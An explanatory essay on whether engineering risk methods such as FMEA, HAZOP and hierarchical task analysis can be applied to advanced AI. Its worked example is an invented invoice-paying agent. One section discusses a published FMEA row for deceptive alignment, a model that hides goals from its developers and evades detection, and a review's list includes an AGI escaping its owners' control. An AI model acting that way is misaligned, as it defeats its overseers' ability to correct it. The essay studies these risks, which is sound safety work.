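# Can formal risk assessment methods be applied to advanced AI systems?

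## What is a formal risk assessment, and what must the analyst already know?

A formal risk assessment is an attempt to work out in advance how a system could cause harm and how much that harm would matter. It is formal because the analyst follows a set procedure and leaves a record, so that others can check or repeat the reasoning. Engineers developed many of these procedures for aircraft, weapons, chemical plants and nuclear reactors. Human factors specialists, who study how people work with machines, added others that examine the work instead of the equipment. Most of the engineers' tools are 50 to 70 years old, according to the MIT safety engineer Leveson (2026) in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*.

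These procedures are hard to apply to advanced AI because they start from a description of the system, and nobody has a full description of what a large AI model can do or what goals it will pursue. How serious this obstacle is depends on exactly what the analyst needs to know, and explaining that requires a few definitions.

### Loss, hazard, failure mode and risk

A loss is an outcome that those responsible for a system regard as unacceptable, such as death or injury. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for one of the newer methods, also includes property damage, pollution, leaked information, a failed mission and a damaged reputation. Choosing the losses is more a value judgement than a technical one, and in the handbook's method, stakeholders make it before any analysis begins.

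A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm if conditions are bad enough. Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with a nuclear power plant. Whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends partly on the wind and on how close the nearest city is. The plant's engineers can control whether the plant releases the material, but they cannot control the wind and may have no say over the city. The release is therefore the hazard, and the deaths are the loss. If the wind is favorable, the hazard can occur without a loss. A hazard also has to be a state that the system never needs to be in. An aircraft in flight can crash, but being in flight is not a hazard, because an aircraft has to fly to be useful.

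A failure mode is a particular way a part or step can fail to do its job. A capacitor can fail open, fail short or drift from its proper value. *Failure Mode*, a reference page from the electrical engineers' association IEEE, treats these as separate failure modes because each has a different effect on the surrounding circuit. Steps in a procedure have failure modes too. For example, a nurse can skip a dose or give it an hour late.

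Failures and hazards are different things. A part can fail harmlessly because a spare takes over, and a system can reach a hazardous state while every part works. Leveson and Thomas describe a day when rental cars brought Washington State's car ferries to a standstill. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the ferries moved, the devices worked as designed and disabled the cars, which could not be taken ashore until enough tow trucks arrived.

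Risk has two definitions in common use. ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), the International Organization for Standardization's standard for organisations of every kind, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad. Safety engineers define it more narrowly, as the probability of harm combined with its severity. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) keep the overall structure of ISO 31000 but prefer the safety engineers' definition for AI, because they consider protecting people the main aim there. That seems right, so "risk" has the narrower sense from here on.

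### Three stages and two directions

ISO divides risk assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation. Before these steps, the organisation sets the scope of the exercise and its criteria, meaning how much and what kind of risk it will accept. US aviation has an unusually precise criterion, which Ziosi and colleagues quote: failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour.

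Leveson and Thomas describe an accident in which moisture corrodes a storage tank, the weakened metal bursts under operating pressure, and fragments injure people nearby. In identification, an analyst would find and describe this possibility. In analysis, the analyst would work out how likely it is, how bad the result would be, and whether existing controls such as inspections would catch the corrosion in time. Evaluation means comparing the results with the criteria and deciding whether the organisation should do nothing further, keep its present controls, look for ways to reduce the risk, order more study, or reconsider its objectives. ISO treats reducing the risk as a separate activity and expects organisations to go through the whole process repeatedly.

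ISO allows the analysis to be qualitative, quantitative or a mixture. It warns that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, which is a problem when the consequences are severe. For such cases, it advises combining several techniques. The third edition of ISO's *Risk management* has reached the committee draft stage and will replace the 2018 text.

An analyst can reason forward, from a fault (such as moisture in the tank) to its consequences, or backward, from an accident (such as the tank bursting) to its possible causes. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works forward from the ways each part or step can fail. In fault tree analysis, the analyst works backward, putting the accident at the top of a diagram and drawing beneath it the combinations of events that could cause it.

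Some methods use both directions. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to each element of a design to find deviations from what the designers intended. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2009) explains in its catalogue of techniques that a HAZOP team works back from a deviation to its causes, whereas FMEA starts with the failure modes. The team also considers the deviation's consequences. Ziosi and colleagues list FMEA among the backward techniques, but the IEC's account fits the procedure better.

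Forward and backward reasoning can miss different accidents. Forward reasoning covers the listed parts, so it tends to miss accidents like the one on the ferries, where no part failed. Backward reasoning can find such accidents, but only if somebody thought to name them. For a poorly understood system, this second limitation may be less of a problem than the first, since people can often say what they fear from a machine without knowing how it works.

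### What the analyst needs before starting

Most of the methods require a system boundary, an intended function, a list of parts or tasks, and some record of past failures.

Someone has to decide what counts as part of the system. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a system is an abstraction in the analyst's mind, and their practical rule is to include whatever the designers have some control over. The rule matters because a hazard is a state of the system, so moving the boundary can turn a condition of the environment into a hazard that someone has a duty to prevent.

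The analyst must also know the system's intended function, because failure means not performing that function. IEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018) states that the purpose of FMEA is to establish how items or processes might fail to perform their function. HAZOP depends equally on knowing the function. Its guide words, such as "more" and "reverse", can't be applied until someone has stated the right amount and the right direction. The IEC's 2009 catalogue lists this dependence as a limitation of HAZOP, because the design and its intent constrain what the team will look at.

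Listing the parts or tasks usually takes the most work. In the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), the analyst divides the equipment level by level, from the whole system down towards its simplest parts. If the lower levels have not been described yet, the analyst stops at the lowest level that has been and goes deeper later. The standard expressly excludes software. Hierarchical task analysis does the same for work by breaking a goal into subgoals. A HAZOP team may need drawings, flow sheets, control logic and operating procedures, but can study an organisation from role descriptions or even a draft contract.

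Analysts use records of past failures to learn which failure modes occur and how often. The Department of Defense lists reliability data among the information that an analysis requires, and ISO calls for historical information alongside current information and expectations about the future. Experience in service can also show that an estimate was wrong. In an example from Leveson and Thomas, a maker of lithium-ion aircraft batteries expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

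Some methods require less detail about the system than others. Leveson complains that the traditional techniques need a fairly detailed schematic or model before anyone can use them, and she and Thomas say their own method can start from an early concept. The IEC's catalogue also includes a preliminary hazard analysis for projects with little design detail, with the caution that it yields only preliminary information. An analyst can therefore assess a system from a thin description, but this limits how much the assessment can find.

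### Advanced AI and the first review of its risks

The following sections examine whether anyone can supply these four inputs for advanced AI, a term that covers three things here. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or outperforms people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps and acts through software tools, for example by running programs or sending messages. By late 2026, agents can complete programming jobs that would take a skilled engineer a day or longer, and some agents work in large teams.

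At least three of the inputs are open to doubt. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers of general-purpose models have to look well beyond the intended uses, and that methods for anticipating misuse are immature. The system's boundaries are unclear because other firms adapt the same model and build it into their own products. Databases of past AI incidents exist, but many rely on voluntary reports, so they may hold the events that drew public attention rather than the most frequent or serious ones.

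Researchers had run into the problem of description earlier, with AGI. For *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, McLean, Read and colleagues (2021) carried out a systematic review, a literature search that follows rules fixed beforehand. In August 2020 they searched three academic databases for peer-reviewed journal articles in English on the risks of AI at or above human level. The search returned 136 records. They removed duplicates and ineligible papers, then added five articles from the bibliographies of those that qualified, for a total of sixteen.

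The reviewers sorted the risks in those articles into six categories:

- an AGI removing itself from the control of its owners or managers
- an AGI being given unsafe goals, or developing them
- the development of unsafe AGI, including through a race to be first
- an AGI with poor ethics, morals and values
- inadequate management of AGI, by present risk management and law
- existential risks, to humanity as a whole

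This is more a list of worries than the result of a hazard analysis, and it mixes levels that an engineer would separate. Human extinction is a loss, while an AGI outside its owners' control is a hazard. A rushed development race is neither, though it could cause hazards.

The methods behind the list were mostly informal. Eight of the sixteen articles were philosophical discussions, five used some kind of model, one was a survey of public perceptions, and two examined existing standards and legal arrangements. Bradley (2020), one of the last two, found critical shortcomings in ISO 31000 and argued that an organisation applying it to AGI would remain vulnerable to risks it had not anticipated. Only one article, by Barrett and Baum (2017), brought together safeguards in society, restraints on the AGI and the design of its goals. It did so with fault trees and influence diagrams.

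McLean and colleagues complained that few studies used formal methods to identify and assess the risks of AGI, and they attributed this partly to poor descriptions of the systems. Most formal methods, they noted, need at least some account of a system's tasks and goals, but only three of the sixteen articles they reviewed specified what the AGI was for. The others discussed a generic AGI without stating its capabilities, goals or likely tasks.

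The count of sixteen deserves some caution because the reviewers left out conference papers, preprints and books, and they acknowledge that computer scientists routinely publish new research at conferences. The search is also more than six years old. But the complaint about description does not depend on the count, and the later studies of an imagined AGI had to begin by writing the missing description.

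### An agent that pays invoices

It is easier to see how the methods work on something smaller than an AGI. Take a company that gives an AI agent the job of paying its suppliers. The example is invented, but the job is an ordinary one, and it has five steps:

1. The agent reads each invoice that a supplier sends.
2. It checks the invoice against the company's orders.
3. If the invoice is for more than 10,000 dollars, it asks a member of staff for approval.
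4. It releases the payment.
5. It records the payment in the company's accounts.

The agent's purpose is to pay suppliers the right amount, once, for things the company ordered. A language model reads the invoices, decides what to do next, and acts through software tools connected to the company's orders, accounts and bank. After checking an invoice of 10,000 dollars or less, the agent pays it without human approval.

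## How does failure mode and effects analysis work?

In an FMEA, the analyst examines each part or step of a system, such as the five steps of the invoice agent, and asks how it could fail, what would cause the failure, what effects the failure would have, and what would catch it. The analyst records the answers in a worksheet with one row for each failure mode.

The US armed forces set out the procedure in 1949 in MIL-P-1629, but Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, found that authors differ on both the year and the organisation behind it. Some credit Ford with creating the method in 1977, although Ford and Toyota were already using it by then. The Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993), a guide from a US defence data centre, credits NASA. The Department of Defense's 1980 standard became the usual reference. The Department cancelled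 it in 1998 without replacing it, but some military contracts still call for it.

FMEA has two main variants. A design FMEA examines how each part of a product could fail to do its job. A process FMEA, the kind hospitals use, examines the steps by which people or machines make a product or deliver a service. Either one becomes a failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) when the analyst also ranks the failure modes by severity and probability.

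An analyst can start from a system's parts or from its functions. Starting from parts, according to the Reliability Analysis Center, requires complete knowledge of the system, along with schematics and a parts list. Starting from functions requires a block diagram and a description of what each block is for, so engineers do it early in a project, before they have chosen the parts. An analyst studying an AI agent has to start from functions, because the agent's owner can say what each step of the job should achieve, but nobody can list the parts inside a large language model and say what each one does.

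### The columns of the worksheet

The Department of Defense's worksheet has ten headings. The first three identify the item and state its function. The fourth covers failure modes and their causes, and here the standard gives the analyst seven prompts:

- operating too early
- failing to operate on time
- operating intermittently
- failing to stop on time
- losing output
- giving degraded output
- any other condition peculiar to the system

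The first six prompts work well on the invoice agent's payment step. The agent could pay before the goods arrive, miss the due date, pay some invoices and skip others, keep paying for a cancelled subscription, stop halfway through a batch, or pay the wrong amount. The seventh prompt has to cover everything else that a language model with access to email and a bank account might do, such as promising a supplier better terms. Because the first six start from the assigned function, they help the analyst find ways the agent could do its job badly, but not actions that were never part of the job.

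The analyst records the phase of the mission in one column, then traces the effects of the failure at three levels. If the agent accepts false bank details from a forged invoice, the local effect is a wrong account number in its working notes. At the next level, the payment step sends money to that account. The end effect is that the company loses the money and still owes the supplier.

The detection column records how an operator would learn of the failure, and whether the signs would be normal, abnormal or misleading. In the forged-invoice case they look normal, because the bank confirms the payment and the accounts balance. The analyst then lists compensating provisions, which are design features or operator actions that cancel or limit the effect, such as a backup, an alarm or a relief valve. The standard also calls for considering what would happen if the operator responded to the warning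 incorrectly.

Severity depends on the worst potential consequence. The Department has four categories:

- catastrophic, for a failure that may cause death or the loss of the aircraft, ship or other weapon system
- critical, for severe injury or damage that ends the mission
- marginal, for minor injury or damage that delays or degrades the mission
- minor, for failures that only lead to unscheduled repairs

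Designers must first try to eliminate the catastrophic and critical failure modes. Where they can't, the remarks column must include the reasons the design is still acceptable, based on its safety features, tests, inspections and history.

While tracing the effects of one failure, the analyst assumes that nothing else in the system has failed. This keeps the work manageable, because 100 failure modes take 100 rows, while covering every possible pair would take another 4,950. It also means the method tends to miss accidents that need several failures together. The standard makes two exceptions. If nobody could detect the first failure, the analyst must look for a second one that would turn it into a catastrophic or critical condition. When the item is a safeguard, the analyst must assume that the emergency it exists for has already happened.

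The criticality part of an FMECA can use real failure rates. For each failure mode, the analyst multiplies four quantities:

criticality = β × α × λ × t

Here λ is the rate at which the part fails, α is the fraction of its failures that take this form, β is the probability that such a failure leads to the loss in question, and t is the operating time. Suppose a relay fails twice in a million hours, half of its failures are failures to open, one in ten of those leads to the loss, and a mission lasts 100 hours. The criticality is then 0.00001, or about one loss in 100,000 missions. This calculation still relies partly on opinion, because the standard describes β as the analyst's judgement. The Reliability Analysis Center warns against reading criticality numbers as anything more than indicators of relative severity. Where no failure rates exist, the analyst sorts failure modes into five levels,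 from "frequent" to "extremely unlikely".

### Rating the invoice agent

Car makers and hospitals have mostly used a simpler scheme. A team rates each failure mode, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, occurrence and detection, then multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number (RPN) between 1 and 1,000. *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria*, a university handout, gives a severity rating of 1 to a failure the customer will probably not notice, and 7 or 8 to faults such as a product that doesn't work. Despite its name, the detection rating is higher for failures that are harder to detect, so one that is almost impossible to catch gets a 10.

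Here are four rows for the invoice agent, shortened to the columns that matter most. All the ratings are invented.

| Failure mode | Cause | End effect | Present safeguard | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent accepts a fraudulent change of bank details | Forged invoice gives a new account | Money goes to a thief and the company still owes the supplier | Supplier complains about not receiving payment | 9 | 3 | 7 | 189 |
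| Agent pays the same invoice twice | Bank's confirmation is late, so the agent tries again | Company has to recover the money | Monthly comparison with bank statements | 5 | 5 | 4 | 100 |
| Agent pays a large invoice without asking for approval | Agent treats one invoice with several instalments as several small ones | Company pays a large false claim | Weekly review of payments | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
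| Agent records a payment under the wrong supplier | Two suppliers have similar names | Staff have to correct the accounts | Quarterly check of supplier statements | 3 | 6 | 5 | 90 |

The team would start with the fraud. Suppose the company now requires an employee to phone the supplier, on a number already on file, before any change of bank details takes effect. A stolen payment would cost as much as before, so severity stays at 9. The agent is still as easy to fool, so occurrence stays at 3. But the phone call will probably expose the forgery before any money moves, so the team lowers detection from 7 to 2. The new RPN is 9 × 3 × 2 = 54.

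A careful team would also add a row for the phone call, because an employee in a hurry might call the number on the forged invoice. The team would rate that row as though a forged invoice had already arrived, following the Department's rule for safeguards.

### The trouble with multiplying ranks

The fraud has now dropped from the top of the list to the bottom, below a bookkeeping slip that wastes an afternoon. The slip also ties with the unapproved payment at 90, although the slip has a severity of 3 and the payment has a severity of 9. Oddities like these result from how the scores are calculated.

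The ratings are ranks, so a severity of 6 is worse than a severity of 3 but not necessarily twice as bad. The product of three ratings therefore has no fixed meaning. For example, the ten severity levels could be relabeled 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling each time. The new labels carry the same information because the order of the levels is unchanged. But the unapproved payment now scores 256 × 2 × 5 = 2,560 and the bookkeeping slip scores 4 × 6 × 5 = 120, so their earlier tie depended on the choice of labels.

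Real scales are just as uneven. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes a hospital scale on which an occurrence rating of 5 means once every six months, 8 means once a month, and 9 means once every three or four days. Going from 5 to 8 multiplies the frequency by six, while going from 8 to 9 multiplies it by eight or nine.

Shebl and colleagues also summarise objections that the engineer Bowles had raised earlier. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as RPNs, and they are concentrated at the low end, with none between 900 and 1,000. The values 60, 72 and 120 can each arise from 24 different combinations of ratings. The same change in a rating can also raise the RPN by very different amounts. With severity listed first, ratings of 3, 8, 8 and of 8, 3, 8 both give 192, but one extra point of severity adds 64 to the first and only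 24 to the second. The RPN therefore rises less when the failure that was already more severe becomes worse, which is hard to defend in a safety method.

The car industry came to accept much of this. In a manual on machinery, the US Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG, 2012) suggested that teams stop using the RPN as their main measure of risk and advised against setting thresholds on it. In 2019 AIAG and the German car makers' association, VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the RPN with a rating called Action Priority (VDA QMC, *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook*, 2023). The team still rates severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, but then looks up the combination in a table instead of multiplying the ratings. According to slides by AIAG and VDA (2019), the table assigns each of the 1,000 combinations a high, medium or low priority and gives most weight to severity, then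 occurrence, then detection. If the priority is high, the team must improve the controls or document why the present ones are acceptable, according to *FMEA AP (Action Priority)* by the software firm Relyence.

A lookup table can distinguish the unapproved payment from the bookkeeping slip, because its makers can decide each combination of ratings separately. The table still reflects a committee's judgement about which failures deserve attention, but readers can see what that judgement is.

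Radiotherapy teams have mostly kept the RPN. The *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (2025) found that 48 of 62 studies used the field's usual form of FMEA, in which a team calculates RPNs and sets a cut-off for high risk. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which covers the checks clinics make on individual patients' treatment, defends the practice but acknowledges that multiplying ranks may not be valid as measurement. It treats the RPN as a "semi-quantitative surrogate score" for comparing the same workflow with and without a given check.

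This is reasonable up to a point. If one rating falls while the other two stay the same, as happened after the company introduced the phone call, the lower number indicates a lower risk. But it doesn't measure how much lower, so going from 189 to 54 doesn't mean the company is three and a half times safer.

### Would another team write the same worksheet?

Action Priority fixes the arithmetic, but it doesn't improve the ratings themselves or identify failure modes that nobody thought of. Researchers have tested for both problems, mainly in hospitals.

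Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2009) compared two teams from two hospitals in the same English health service trust. Each team carried out its own FMEA on the same process, the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Westgard's *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (2012) reports the results. The teams divided the process similarly, one into 8 steps and the other into 10. Each found about 50 failure modes, but only 17 appeared on both lists. One team's RPNs added up to 1,165 and the other's to 4,518, and the teams did not agree on the five most important failures. They made 26 and 39 recommendations, and 9 were the same.

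Two teams are a small sample, and some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the hospitals. Even so, a manager who had commissioned only one of these analyses could not have known how much its results depended on who was on the team.

In their 2012 study, Shebl and colleagues checked the same two analyses against other evidence. A researcher shadowed pharmacists on the wards for two weeks and confirmed that the teams had mapped the main steps correctly. But the teams had foreseen the type of failure in only 13 of the 22 relevant incident reports in the trust's database from the previous three years. Seven of the nine they missed involved omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. This gap is strange because skipping a step is among the first things the method should prompt a team to consider.

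The teams also rated the failures as much more frequent and severe than the incident reports suggested. They expected most of the failures to recur at least monthly, whereas staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The teams gave most of the failures a severity between 5 and 7, but every matching report described minor harm or none. This comparison is weaker evidence than the missed doses, because staff don't report everything that goes wrong. Teams also tend to imagine a bad outcome when they rate a possible failure, while reports describe what happened.

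*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared a healthcare version of FMEA with the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), a quicker method in which a facilitator asks "what if" questions at each step. One workshop used FMEA and the other used SWIFT to examine the same London service for patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. Each workshop had five participants, with matching professional backgrounds, and used the same facilitators and the same breakdown of the work.

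The FMEA workshop listed 72 risks and the SWIFT workshop listed 61. Of the 72 FMEA risks, 16 had a full match on the SWIFT list, 14 had a partial match and 42 were missing. The FMEA group judged 12 risks both serious and worth further analysis, and none of these had a full match on the SWIFT list. One of the risks SWIFT missed was that a patient would leave without understanding a new dose.

Potts and colleagues used the overlap to estimate the total number of risks, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing some, then counting how many turn up in a second catch. SWIFT found about 32 per cent of the risks on the FMEA list. If its 61 risks were the same share of all the risks in the service, the total would be about 190. On that estimate, the two workshops together missed roughly 80. The calculation assumes that every risk is equally easy to find, but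 obvious risks tend to appear on both lists. This inflates the overlap, so the true total may well be higher.

Some of the gaps came from how the exercise was set up. Earlier investigations of the service had found serious problems in communication with family doctors and other services, but these were largely absent from both workshops. The breakdown of the work had already excluded them, because it covered only what the service itself controlled. The FMEA group also asked whether patients understood their treatment more generally, but set the question aside because it did not fit the structure of the exercise.

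The FMEA in this study took six hours including lunch, which is shorter than experts recommend, and nobody in either group had used such methods before. A longer session might have found more, but FMEA already takes a lot of staff time. Franklin, Shebl and Barber, in an editorial that Westgard quotes, estimated that a healthcare FMEA typically takes 96 hours of staff time, and complained that its scores give an "unwarranted impression of objectivity and precision".

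Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, found that individual team members rated the same failure modes very differently, and that the order of priority depended on the scoring procedure. They preferred to have the team agree on each score, because the discussion brings out the reasons for different ratings.

These studies are small, but their findings are consistent. FMEA gets people who know a process to talk systematically about how it could go wrong, and four of the five participants in Potts and colleagues' FMEA workshop said it had changed their understanding of the risks in their work. But FMEA doesn't produce a complete list of failures, or a ranking that another team would reproduce, even when people analyse work they do every week, as they did in these studies.

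### A row for deceptive alignment

Analysts have used FMEA on working AI products, but its categories fit less well when the failure lies in what a model is trying to do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) gives an example in which the failure mode is deceptive alignment, where a model behaves as its developers want during training and testing but has other goals that it will pursue when it gets the chance.

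Their row reads roughly as follows:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | The mechanism that aligns the model, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback |
| Failure mode | Deceptive alignment occurs |
| Cause | Training rewards outputs that trick human reviewers |
| Effect | The AI takes harmful actions that nobody asked for, causing economic or physical damage |
| Severity | Catastrophic |
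| Occurrence | Low but non-zero |
| Detection | Extremely low |

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a training method in which people compare or score a model's outputs, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what those people prefer. It is a stage in making the model rather than a part of the finished product, so a row about it belongs in a process FMEA, like a row about faulty heat treatment in a steelworks. Analyzing the process avoids the problem Touzet and colleagues describe, which is that a modern model isn't an assembly of parts that people designed and can interpret one by one.

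The cause is less satisfactory because it could lead to two different problems. Training that rewards outputs for fooling reviewers might produce a model with hidden goals, or one that has merely learned to write confident answers with mistakes that reviewers overlook. A developer could find the second problem by checking answers more carefully, but the first might remain undetected after any amount of checking. The two problems need separate rows because the same safeguard won't catch both.

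Analysts have very little evidence on which to base the occurrence rating for an AI system. The Department of Defense tells analysts to look first for reliability tests of the specific equipment under the conditions in which it will be used, and otherwise to use a handbook of failure rates or experience with similar items in similar use. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that AI lacks the historical data and that testing in near-realistic conditions is intractable. Good behaviour in a test is also weak evidence that a model is honest, because a deceptive model would behave well too. Experience with older models has the same weakness, because successful deception would also leave a record with no detected cases.

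Even the unit for counting failures is unclear. Engineers can count failures among thousands of relays, but every copy of an AI model has the same internal settings. If one copy is deceptive, the others probably are too, so a million copies in use are closer to one trial than to a million independent ones.

"Low but non-zero" could therefore mean almost anything. On the ten-point scales of the invoice example, the row would get a severity of 10 and a detection rating of 10, since a low chance of detection earns a high number. An occurrence rating of 1 would then give an RPN of 100, the same as for paying an invoice twice, while a rating of 3 would give 300, well above the RPN for the forged invoice. No available evidence can settle which rating is right. The severity scale also cannot show that a catastrophe is far more than one point worse than a stolen payment.

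Touzet and colleagues explain that the detection rating is "extremely low" because the deception is, by definition, not obvious. But a detection rating should describe how well a specific safeguard works, as the 2 for the phone call did, and that can't be inferred from a definition. A developer could get some evidence for a rating by deliberately training models to deceive and counting how many of them its tests expose. This would at least give a measured catch rate for planted deception, though deception that arises by itself during training might look different.

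Touzet and colleagues conclude that the extreme criticality of this row justifies significant investment in measuring and reducing the risk, though they prefer structured expert estimates of probability to ratings of this kind. Their conclusion about investment is sensible, but the severity rating is enough to support it, because the Department's procedure gives a catastrophic failure mode first priority whatever its frequency.

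The older standard's rule for undetectable failures is more useful. Under this rule, the analyst assumes the hidden failure has already happened and looks for a second failure that would make it catastrophic. For the invoice agent, the analyst would assume the model already has the goal of stealing from the company. The second failure might then be a bank permission with no spending limit, or an employee who has stopped making the phone calls. The rule was written for hardware, and a deceptive agent, unlike hardware, might actively look for a second failure to exploit. But the company can check the permission and the phone calls without first estimating how likely deception is.

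## How does hierarchical task analysis predict errors?

The hospital teams that overlooked omitted doses in their FMEAs had to think of the failure modes themselves. Human factors specialists have two methods that depend less on the analyst's imagination. In hierarchical task analysis (HTA), the analyst breaks a job into small steps. In the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA), the analyst then checks each step against a fixed list of errors, which includes omitting the step.

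Annett and Duncan introduced HTA in 1967, when industry needed to train people to control steel and petrochemical plants. The established method, time-and-motion study, records a worker's movements, which suits repetitive manual work. But automation had turned much of the work into watching instruments and making decisions, which an observer can't see.

### Goals, plans and a rule for stopping

A hierarchical task analysis (HTA) begins with the purpose of the task. *Hierarchical Task Analysis* (Annett, 2003) explains that a list of actions can mislead because people doing complex work reach the same goal by different routes, depending on the circumstances. The analyst states the goal as a condition that someone can check, such as "the supplier has received the right amount". The analyst then divides the goal into subgoals, and those into smaller ones. The subgoals under any one goal should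 not overlap, and together they should cover everything the goal requires.

Annett's unit of analysis is the operation, which consists of a goal, an input, an action and feedback. The input is the circumstance that starts the operation, and the feedback shows whether the worker has reached the goal. When a clerk pays an invoice, the input is an invoice that has passed its checks, the action is sending the money, and the feedback is the bank's confirmation.

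The analyst also writes plans, which state when and in what order to pursue the subgoals. Many plans are fixed sequences. Others involve a choice, such as "if the invoice doesn't match the order, query it", or require people to pursue two subgoals at once, as when one doctor keeps a patient breathing while another operates.

Suppose for now that a human clerk does the invoice job. The tree might look like this:

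- 0 Pay suppliers the right amount, once, for things the company ordered
  - 1 Read the invoice
    - 1.1 Find the supplier's name, the invoice number and the amount
    - 1.2 Find the bank details
  - 2 Check the invoice against the company's records
    - 2.1 Find the matching order
    - 2.2 Compare the goods and the amount with the order
    - 2.3 Confirm that nobody has paid the invoice already
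    - 2.4 Compare the bank details with those on file
  - 3 Get approval
    - 3.1 Send the invoice to a manager
    - 3.2 Read the manager's answer
  - 4 Release the payment
    - 4.1 Select the supplier in the bank's system
    - 4.2 Enter the amount
    - 4.3 Confirm the payment
  - 5 Record the payment in the accounts

*Plan 0:* Do 1, then 2. If any check fails, query the invoice with the supplier and stop. If the invoice is for more than 10,000 dollars, do 3, and continue only if the manager approves. Then do 4 and 5.

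*Plan 2:* Do 2.1 first, then 2.2 to 2.4 in any order.

*Plans 1, 3 and 4:* Do the steps in order.

An analyst could keep dividing these steps down to single keystrokes. Annett and Duncan's rule was to stop when the probability of failure multiplied by the cost of failure is acceptably low. Suppose the clerk misfiles one payment in 100, and each mistake takes 20 dollars of staff time to correct. The expected cost of failure at step 5 is then 20 cents per invoice, and the analyst can leave the step undivided. If the clerk misses false bank details on one invoice in 2,000, and the average theft is 8,000 dollars, the expected cost at step 2.4 is 4 dollars per invoice. The analyst would divide that step further, perhaps into opening the supplier's file, finding the account number and comparing the digits.

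Unlike a risk priority number, this product has a clear meaning, because it multiplies a real probability by a real cost. Annett acknowledges that analysts may have to estimate both in practice. The rule is also somewhat circular, since the analyst has to judge how likely a step is to fail before breaking it down. If everyone wrongly believes a step is safe, the analyst won't break it down.

Medical teams have mostly used judgement to decide when to stop dividing a task into subgoals. Lavelle, White and colleagues (2020), in *Human reliability analysis of bronchoscope-assisted percutaneous dilatational tracheostomy*, studied an operation in which three doctors put a breathing tube through a patient's neck, and divided the operation into 395 subgoals. Lucey, Kennedy and colleagues (2023), in *The application of human reliability analysis to carpal tunnel decompression*, divided a common hand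 operation into 46. Both teams stopped when they agreed that further detail would add little. The tracheostomy is more complicated, but some of the difference may reflect how finely each team divided the task. Lavelle and colleagues point out that numbing the skin could be one subgoal or a series of needle movements.

### Checking each step against a list

Embrey introduced SHERPA in 1986, and its first users worked in the nuclear and petrochemical industries. The analyst takes each bottom-level step of the HTA and classifies it as one of five types. Each type has its own errors, 24 in all:

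| Type of step | Possible errors |
|---|---|
| Action | Too long or too short; mistimed; wrong direction; too little or too much; misaligned; right action on wrong object; wrong action on right object; omitted; incomplete; wrong action on wrong object |
| Checking | Omitted; incomplete; right check on wrong object; wrong check on right object; mistimed; wrong check on wrong object |
| Retrieval | Information not obtained; wrong information obtained; retrieval incomplete |
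| Communication | Information not communicated; wrong information communicated; communication incomplete |
| Selection | Omitted; wrong selection |

The analyst keeps only the errors that could credibly happen. For each one, the analyst describes the error and its consequence, then looks for a recovery, a later step at which the worker could notice and correct the mistake. Finally, the analyst records the error's probability, its criticality (how much it matters) and possible remedies. *Using SHERPA to Predict Design-Induced Error on the Flight Deck*, by Harris, Stanton and colleagues, rates probability as low if the error hardly ever occurs, medium if it has occurred once or twice, and high if it occurs frequently.

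Step 2.4 of the invoice job, comparing the bank details, is a checking step. Five of the six checking errors are credible. The sixth, a wrong check on a wrong object, would require the clerk to make two unrelated mistakes at once.

Step 4.2, entering the amount, is an action. Most of the ten action errors don't apply to typing a number into a box, because typing has no direction and needs no alignment. An incomplete entry, with the last digit missing, is the same mistake as entering too little. That leaves three possible errors. The ratings below are invented.

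| Step | Error | Description | Consequence | Recovery | Probability | Criticality | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | Omitted | Clerk knows the supplier and skips the check | Forged invoice sends money to a thief | None | Medium | High | Bank's system blocks accounts that are not on file |
| 2.4 | Incomplete | Clerk compares only the last four digits | Similar account number gets through | None | Low | High | Software compares the whole number |
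| 2.4 | Right check on wrong object | Clerk opens the file of a supplier with a similar name | Genuine invoice fails the check, so payment is late | Query to the supplier | Medium | Low | Clerk looks up files by supplier number |
| 2.4 | Wrong check on right object | Clerk compares the name of the bank instead of the account number | Thief with an account at the same bank gets the money | None | Low | High | Software compares the whole number |
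| 2.4 | Mistimed | Clerk compares the details after paying | Clerk discovers the forgery too late | None | Low | High | Payment screen stays locked until the check is complete |
| 4.2 | Too little or too much | Clerk types an extra zero | Company pays ten times what it owes | 4.3, if the clerk reads the screen | Medium | High | Software copies the amount from the invoice |
| 4.2 | Right action on wrong object | Clerk types the amount from another open invoice | Supplier gets the wrong amount | 4.3 | Low | Medium | System opens one invoice at a time |
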